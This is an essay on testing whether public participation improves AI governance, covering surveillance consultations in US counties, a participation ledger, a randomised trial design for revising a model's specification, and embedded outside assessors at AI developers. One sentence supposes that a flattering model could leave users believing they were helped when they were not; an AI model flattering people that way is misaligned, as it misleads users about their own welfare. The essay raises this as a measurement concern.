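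In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use a computer model to score families reported to the child welfare hotline. The county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and cited six meetings. Pandey and Saxena found that the people consulted were staff, service providers, advocates, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists affected families as participants. In Detroit, police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the council's approval. Residents later testified against it for months, but the council voted in 2020 to extend the contract. Oakland, California, has a stricter system. Its council must consider the advice of a privacy commission before approving surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits outweigh the costs. But a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents that the commission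 had requested.

Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies can act only on input that fits categories the agencies set before anyone speaks. For example, officials record concerns about data security, which is a category, but lose the demand "do not deploy this at all," which doesn't fit any of them. The two call this the legibility trap and maintain that it occurs even when everyone involved has good intentions.

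The documents show that objections went missing or failed, but they can't show that the categories were the reason. Officials may have understood the objections and rejected them. In Detroit, a councilman explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. He may have been wrong, but he was weighing the residents' demand against another one, as elected representatives are supposed to do. The account of that meeting also comes from a radio station's report, and the journalist chose what to include, so it is weak evidence of how official records filter testimony.

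Detroit and Oakland are stronger evidence against this argument, because opponents of surveillance in both cities turned their objections into law. Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police themselves define. The Oakland lawsuit was possible because Oakland's ordinance had given the commission a claim to the documents. Records can therefore help the public constrain an agency, as long as someone outside the agency has the power to use them. Pandey and Saxena partly accept this. They describe Oakland as a partial escape from the trap, and they recommend that agencies publish demands not to deploy a system, which would be pointless if recording such demands always made them ineffective.

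They also say they would be proved wrong by a well-designed process that gave a community real control over a public AI system without outside legal authority. They found none in the studies they reviewed. However, their own cases all involved organised opposition, and disputes that officials settled quietly by giving way would leave fewer documents to study.

The Snohomish case fits part of the theory. The organisers asked how the county should use AI, and one member who had hoped to "stop everything" came to accept that this was not an option. The environmental demands went into an appendix, a placement that Pandey and Saxena treat as a sign that officials regard a contribution as peripheral. But members forced those demands into the report against the facilitators' initial wishes, so the categories were not entirely fixed in advance.

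### What a ledger can prove

Mushkani's proposed participation ledger would make this kind of tracing routine by linking each contribution to a change in a system or policy and to a repeatable test. Each entry also records who made the contribution, in what role, and on what terms others may use it. People can add entries but cannot secretly rewrite them, because each entry carries a digital fingerprint of its contents.

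Snohomish's entry for the rule on emails would list the recommendation, its date, its share of the vote and the clause of the ordinance that cites it. The test might be an audit of 200 randomly chosen replies that staff wrote with AI, done before the rule and again a year later, to count how many disclosed the use of AI.

Such an entry could prove that the recommendation came before the clause, and the audit could show that staff behaved differently afterwards, but neither could prove that the recommendation caused the clause. Mushkani acknowledges this, describing the links as a record of what a system's maintainers claim to have changed and in response to what. A county that had planned the rule in January could still cite the assembly in October, and the entry would look the same as if the assembly had inspired the rule. The fingerprints protect an entry from tampering but don't ensure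 that it was true when written. Officials could also leave out inconvenient contributions.

The ledger would be more useful as evidence if it included a dated entry for the government's plans before the consultation opens. It would also help to record every rejected contribution and the reason for rejecting it, so that readers can see what was left out.

Besides providing evidence, the ledger would let authorised community representatives file a request to pause an AI function, for example until it passes a test, but only within an organisation that had agreed to honour such requests. No government has yet tried the full design. Mushkani has checked only that sample entries fit the ledger's format, and he warns that organisations might fill in the fields for show or use the ledger to keep track of dissenters.

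### Telling influence from legitimation

Some critics suspect that governments consult people mainly to make settled decisions look democratic. A participant in Snohomish had the same suspicion after seeing a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence plate cameras and software that suggests questions to emergency call operators. The participant asked "Why are we here" if the county is already using them. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey finding that only 32% of people across OECD countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

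The number of recommendations a government adopts doesn't show whether public input changed its plans. Imagine two counties that each receive 35 recommendations and adopt 20. The first had already planned all 20. The second had planned only eight, and the other 12 were ones it had not intended to adopt or had even opposed. Both adopted 57% of the recommendations, but only the second shows any sign that residents changed its plans.

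If a consultation only serves to legitimise a decision, the decision will be the same whatever people say. When the public agrees with the government, this looks the same as real influence, so the informative cases are those where they disagree. Evidence of influence would be an official giving up something they wanted and could have kept, such as a signed contract or control over a budget, when no election, lawsuit or scandal explains it.

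By that standard, we would learn little about Snohomish from the email rule. We would learn more from the assembly's proposal for an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees, because a board costs money and would let outsiders question staff about their choice of tools. We would learn even more from a restriction on a tool the county already uses.

A council may have a good reason to reject a recommendation, such as a conflict with state law, so a rejection doesn't prove that the consultation was a sham. The public can also influence policy before it has spoken. If Snohomish's officials dropped a plan in March because they expected the assembly to oppose it, the assembly changed policy without making a recommendation, and only the abandoned draft would show it.

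## Designing a study that could settle the claim

Process tracing can show that residents changed a county's policy, but not whether the new policy is better than the one officials would have written. To find that out, researchers need to compare many decisions of the same kind, some made with the public and some without. An AI developer can do this by revising one document in several ways and training models on each revision. Governments can do something similar, though it takes years and dozens of agencies.

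### Four ways to revise one document

A study could focus on the part of a behaviour specification that covers advice on health and money. This part sets out when the model should answer directly, when it should send someone to a doctor or a debt adviser, and how it should treat a person in distress. It suits a test because people who have been ill or in debt may know things that developers don't, and because researchers can measure the effects of bad advice.

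The study has four conditions:

- No revision: the company keeps the existing text.
- Staff revision: small teams of the company's own employees rewrite it.
- Expert revision: doctors, debt advisers and ethicists from outside the company rewrite it.
- Public deliberation: panels of residents, chosen by lottery, hear evidence, discuss the text and vote on changes.

The last three conditions get equal budgets. If a public panel costs $100,000 to run, each staff team and each expert group gets $100,000 worth of time and help. Otherwise, a panel might produce a better document only because more work went into it. Every group gets the same briefing and the same number of weeks, and no group sees another's work.

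The expert condition matters because the panels might beat the staff only because they bring in outsiders. If panels and experts both beat the staff but tie with each other, the company gained from asking outsiders, whether or not they were members of the public. If all three revisions beat the old text by the same amount, the text needed revising and it didn't matter who revised it. The study would support the strong claim that public deliberation improves a model more than the same money spent another way only if the panels beat both the staff and the experts. A tie with the experts would still help the case for choosing panels on grounds of legitimacy, since the panels would have done just as well.

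The texts must differ only in the behavior they require. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the public's list and the company's also differed in length and repetition. In this study, one editor, who doesn't know which group is which, turns each group's decisions into 20 rules of similar length. The group then corrects the draft through a go-between. Because every text is a list of rules, the study would miss any advantage of worked examples, which a panel might have preferred to write.

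The company trains every model from the same starting point, with the same number of examples and updates. It also trains on the unrevised text in this way, so that extra training alone can't explain a difference. It trains three models on each revised text, each with a different random seed.

The study cannot randomly assign people to be employees or cardiologists, so it randomizes only which members of each group take part, which facilitator a panel gets and which model each rater uses. It therefore compares panels with this company's staff, and the result might differ at a developer with better or worse policy staff.

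### One main outcome at each level

| Level | Main outcome | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Share of a text's changes that appear in none of 11 staff texts | Two readers who don't know who wrote which text |
| Behaviour | Share of 500 new prompts on which the model departs from the unrevised model's answer in the way its text requires | Graders who see the two answers in random order |
| Welfare | Share of people who say, a month after asking the model about a problem of their own, that its help left them better off | Those people, who don't know which model they used |

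For the influence measure, the readers compare each staff text with the other 11 staff texts, and each panel's text with 11 staff texts chosen at random. An unusual change isn't necessarily a good one, but if the panels propose only changes that staff teams also propose, they can't have improved the model by adding ideas.

The developer must agree in advance to train on whatever each group writes, so the study measures what public input could achieve if the developer followed it. It would not show whether developers follow public input in ordinary business, which needs process tracing.

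Researchers can compare panels with staff on each of the three outcomes in order, then compare panels with experts on the welfare outcome, stopping at the first test that fails to reach the 5% threshold. Because a later result counts only if all the earlier ones succeeded, the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5% without the stricter threshold of a Bonferroni correction.

The raters should be a sample of the public that excludes anyone who sat on a panel. The researchers should also recruit samples of the people this advice affects most, such as those with a long-term illness or serious debts, and report their answers separately.

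People may say that a flattering model helped them when it didn't, so the researchers should check what happened next to some of the raters, for example whether someone with worrying symptoms saw a doctor. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote each answer should review several thousand answers and mark the dangerous ones. The researchers should also give every model standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

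These checks need limits set beforehand. The plan might allow the panels' models to give dangerous answers at most half a percentage point more often than the staff's models. They would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay below that limit. This keeps them from passing merely because the study was too small to detect a problem.

### Two models with a million users each

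Suppose a company has one panel and one staff team each write a text, trains a model on each text, and gives each model to a million people. Of the people using the panel's model, 54% say it left them better off, compared with 50% for the staff's. The standard error from sampling users is about 0.07 percentage points, so these two models certainly differ.

But another panel would have written another text. Suppose that panels differ from one another by 3 points (standard deviation), and that staff teams do too. Even if the two methods were equally good on average, the gap between one panel and one staff team would have a standard deviation of

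√2 × 3 ≈ 4.2 points,

and it would be 4 points or more about a third of the time. The unit of analysis has to be the process, meaning one panel or one team with the text it wrote. Two million users of two models still provide only one process per condition.

The lottery experiment by Sana and colleagues used only one panel, and even 15,000 rankings by the AI judge couldn't make up for that. They note that averaging over several independently drawn panels could reduce the variation that comes from drawing a single panel.

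The number of processes needed in each condition is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation between processes of the same kind. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the true difference is δ, the study has an 80% chance of finding a significant result. For a difference of 4 points and a standard deviation of 3,

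n = 2 × 7.84 × 9 / 16 ≈ 8.8,

or 9 processes per condition.

That assumes the researchers know each process's score exactly. If 1,000 raters judge each process and about half of them say yes, sampling error adds a variance of 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5. The total variance rises from 9 to 11.5, and n rises to 11.3, or 12 processes per condition. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Standard deviation between processes | Raters per process | Difference to detect | Processes per condition |
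|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Unlimited | 4 points | 9 |
| 3 points | 1,000 | 4 points | 12 |
| 3 points | 100 | 4 points | 34 |
| 6 points | 1,000 | 4 points | 38 |
| 3 points | 1,000 | 2 points | 46 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples, and a more exact calculation raises the 12 to 13.

The 3-point figure is a guess, because no published experiment has had many panels revise the same AI document. A pilot with four panels and four staff teams would help only a little. If it gave an estimate of 3 points, the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 6.6. The researchers should plan for the upper part of that range, or agree in advance on a rule for adding processes that doesn't depend on which condition is ahead.

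Training several models on each text reduces another source of noise, though it can't replace adding more panels. For the noisier set of keys in the answer-key experiment, averaging three runs would cut the variance between runs from about 6.8 to about 2.3. The 3 points assumed above include the training noise left after averaging.

### The bill, and some cheaper tests

The study needs 36 processes, 12 in each of the three revision conditions, and 108 trained models, plus perhaps another 12 trained on the unrevised text. At $100,000 each, the processes cost $3.6 million, and 36,000 raters at $30 each add about $1.1 million. These prices are invented, and they leave out computing and the extra samples of affected groups. But the total would probably be several million dollars, which is a lot for a university but manageable for a leading AI company.

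A trial on small models would need less computing, but it could miss an effect that would matter in a commercial product. In the experiment by Sana and colleagues, the advantage of reweighting the raters was 0.038 on their ranking scale for the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and twice that, 0.076, for the largest, which had 8 billion.

Comparing the texts before training any models takes even less work. When Bell and colleagues showed their two lists of principles to 51 readers, 43 thought the list based on people's reasons and values had the better moral grounding, two chose the other and six called it a tie. Forty would rather have that list govern AI, and ten preferred the other. But as their bias results showed, readers' approval of a text is a poor substitute for testing the model. The comparison is more useful for deciding whether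 to stop early, because there is little point in training 100 models if readers who don't know who wrote which rules find no difference in substance between the panels' and the staff's.

A company that has already held one public consultation could hold it again with new participants and new moderators. If the second group asks for very different things, the first result depended largely on who took part. The company could also ask staff to predict the recommendations beforehand, which would add almost nothing to the cost.

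These partial tests can save money by ruling out an effect early, but they don't measure welfare, so they can't show that people are better off.

### Letting a lottery decide which agencies go first

A similar design works for policy if governments plan more citizens' panels than they can hold at once. Suppose 40 state and county agencies plan to use AI to help decide applications for benefits. There is money for 20 panels now and 20 in four years, and a lottery decides which agencies go first. Every agency eventually gets a panel, which makes the lottery easier to defend.

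Before the draw, every agency files a dated plan for its AI system, including the rules it expects to adopt and the budget. Researchers pair similar agencies and randomly draw one from each pair to go early. The 20 early agencies hold their panels, while the 20 waiting agencies receive the same money and staff time to review their own AI systems without the public. This avoids the problem of the Russian trial, in which participation came with full-time consultants. Agencies that share software or managers should enter the draw as one unit, since a rule adopted by one would soon spread to the others.

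Researchers measure influence by counting the changes to each filed plan that officials had opposed or not intended. Waiting agencies will change their plans too, so the difference between the groups estimates what the panels added. Auditors measure behaviour by checking 200 randomly chosen decisions at each agency. A suitable welfare outcome is the share of eligible applicants who wrongly lose a benefit.

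Agencies differ more than panels of similar people do. If their error rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a fall of 4 points takes

2 × 7.84 × 36 / 16 ≈ 35 agencies per group,

before allowing for sampling error in the audits. Measuring error rates before the draw helps a great deal. If an agency's earlier and later rates have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier rate multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which brings it down to about 18. The 20 agencies in each group would then be just enough.

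Researchers should follow the agencies for the full four years, because staff might find ways around a new rule that leave it with no effect, and early gains might fade, as Spada found in Brazil. The clean comparison ends when the waiting agencies get their panels, because agencies that have already had panels are a poor control group. Researchers can still check whether the second wave of agencies improves as the first did.

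Waiting agencies might also put off difficult decisions until their own panel meets, which would make the early group look better than it is. Requiring every agency to adopt a first policy within a year limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The results will also apply only to agencies willing to enter the lottery, which excludes those that want no public scrutiny.

### Safeguards and the errors they prevent

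A pre-analysis plan prevents researchers from choosing outcomes after seeing the results. It should also set the number of processes to be studied. Otherwise, a disappointed sponsor could fund extra panels and stop when the average looked better.

If supporters and sceptics design the study together, neither side can set the other up to fail. As in the psychotherapy trials, each side runs its own condition. Both sides agree on which outcomes to measure, and the sceptics choose half of the test prompts. Each side also writes down beforehand which result would change its mind. An advocate who has approved the panels can't later dismiss a bad result by saying the panels weren't really deliberative.

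An independent evaluator with the right to publish prevents the company from suppressing an unwelcome result and reduces the effect of researcher allegiance. The evaluator should hold the key that links each model to its source and consult it only after the analysis is complete.

A public register that lists each panel before it meets prevents unsuccessful ones from disappearing from the results.

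Releasing null results prevents a published record made up of lucky findings. Suppose ten developers each run this study and panels make no difference. The chance that at least one of them finds a significant benefit is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

If that developer alone published its result, readers would see one successful trial and no failures. A null result can also be informative. With 12 processes per condition and the variances assumed above, the confidence interval around an estimate of zero would extend about 3 points either way, which would rule out the 4-point gain the study is designed to detect.

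### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The evaluator would have to work inside the company for months, with access to models that the public never sees. Some outsiders already check safety this way through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators use a developer's internal systems and documents, usually in its offices. The first took place in March 2026, when one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on the result, and that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information.

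In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access fell well short of the promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, for example, and Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

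Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that doesn't study public participation, but its terms show what a trial of participation would have to negotiate. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Transluce controls its report and will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A trial of participation should publish the same kind of list so that readers can see where the evidence has gaps.

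Under its terms, Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Nearly all of the 120 models in the four-condition study would be internal, so an evaluator under this rule could publish almost nothing. The trial's agreement would have to explicitly exempt its models from the rule and guarantee publication of every main outcome.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo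 may say so.

That rule about employees would make influence harder to measure. The most useful thing an employee could tell an evaluator is that the company had already planned to make a change before consulting the public, and the company would have a reason not to confirm it. An evaluator who collected dated drafts before the consultation began could establish this from the documents instead.

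*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But in a trial of public participation, it would let a company improve the model that scored worse and then announce that the problem no longer existed. The evaluator should therefore keep unaltered copies of all the models and publish the original scores.

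A company testing public input should commit to the trial before the evaluator chooses which part of the specification to test. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who decide case by case whether to allow a review may be more willing when they expect good results. A company that agreed to test public input only on its least controversial rules would create the same selection bias.

### Anthropic's usage data

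Welfare is the hardest outcome to measure, but a developer's records of real conversations would help. In spring 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that each team chose its own questions and studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. As written, these publication rights are stronger than Transluce's.

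The researchers never saw the conversations. Claude read each one and answered their questions about it, and they received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. This protects users but makes misleading answers hard to catch. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it suspected bad wording had produced misleading categories. That decision may well have been right, but in a trial, a sponsor shouldn't be able to drop an outcome after seeing the data, so the plan would need a rule for such cases.

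Anthropic paid for the analysis and chose teams it already knew. It drew a new sample for each study, and the programme doesn't support following the same people over time. So a researcher could count how many users pushed back against a refusal but couldn't find out whether those users were better off a month later.

METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a new model's release, so METR could compare the two periods. Anthropic could go further by running a trial that randomly assigns users to models trained on either the panels' texts or the staff's. The outside team could then ask the same questions about both groups. A follow-up survey of a separate group of consenting users would measure welfare. The researchers should also have people, or another company's model, grade some consenting users' conversations, in case Claude's judgments favour one version of itself.

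### Too slow, too costly, or wrong for the subject

Developers release new models every few months, so the exact size of an effect measured in a long trial will be out of date when the results arrive. The results should still be useful, because the study compares ways of revising a document, and companies will go on revising their specifications whatever model they train. Parts of the work can also be quick. Anthropic's partnerships began in February 2026, and the first findings were public by August.

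Researchers can also time a trial to fit decisions that officials are already making. J-PAL's *Advancing Citizen Engagement in Kenya's Participatory Budgeting System through Fiscal Transparency*, a project page from a network that specialises in randomised trials, describes a pilot with about 1,000 citizens during the 2026/27 budget consultations in five Kenyan counties. A control group gets reminders about filing taxes, a second group gets notice of budget meetings with plain summaries of the documents, and a third also gets short lessons and an AI assistant. Half of those in the second and third groups later hear what citizens asked for and how officials replied. Results are due in early 2027. The pilot can show whether information brings people to meetings and keeps them involved, but not whether participation improves a county's budget, because it assigns individuals to groups and everyone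 in a county lives with the same budget. The policy trial, by contrast, has to assign whole agencies, and it can't be quick.

The objection about cost is fair for small claims, such as a company saying only that it listened to 1,000 people. But Frazier's plan would tie federal contracts to a council's choices, and Landemore and Tang want a global assembly to influence the pace of AI development. If governments build institutions on that scale because they expect better results, it is reasonable to spend a few million dollars testing that expectation.

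The hardest objection to a trial is that good participation is adaptive. A skilled facilitator changes the agenda when a group gets stuck, invites a witness nobody had planned for, or spends an extra day on a dispute. A trial that gave every panel the same script would test a worse process than the one supporters of participation recommend. If it found no effect, researchers couldn't tell whether the script was to blame.

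Researchers can run a trial without a script by fixing the budget, the question and the decision at stake, and leaving the rest to the facilitators. The trial then estimates the average effect of letting a capable team run a panel as it thinks best. This freedom also increases the variation between panels. If it doubled the standard deviation from 3 points to 6 in every condition, the study would need 38 processes per condition instead of 12.

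Even then, an average wouldn't explain why some panels did better than others. Researchers should observe a sample of the panels and trace how each important change came about. Facilitators could learn from this, and it would help distinguish a panel that never had a real discussion from one that had a good one and still produced a poor text.

### How much evidence each claim needs

Claims further down the table are stronger and generally need the evidence for the earlier ones too.

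| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "We consulted the public." | An account of who took part, how the organisers chose them, what they were asked and what they said |
| "Deliberation changed people's views." | Surveys before and after, with a randomly assigned control group and a follow-up of everyone invited |
| "The public changed our decision." | Dated plans from before the consultation, and a change that officials had not intended and that other pressures don't explain |
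| "Public input changed how our model behaves." | Several models trained on the text with the public's changes and several on the text without them, all given the same new prompts |
| "Public input made our model better." | Several independent public and staff processes with equal budgets, fresh raters who don't know the source, a measure of welfare, and safety and capability checks |
| "Public deliberation is the best use of the money." | The same study with an expert condition at equal cost |
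| "Citizens' panels improve AI policy." | A lottery among agencies, equal money and staff for those that wait, and measures of welfare over several years |
| "Public participation in governing AI improves outcomes." | Both kinds of trial, repeated by independent teams with different developers, countries and subjects, with every null result published |
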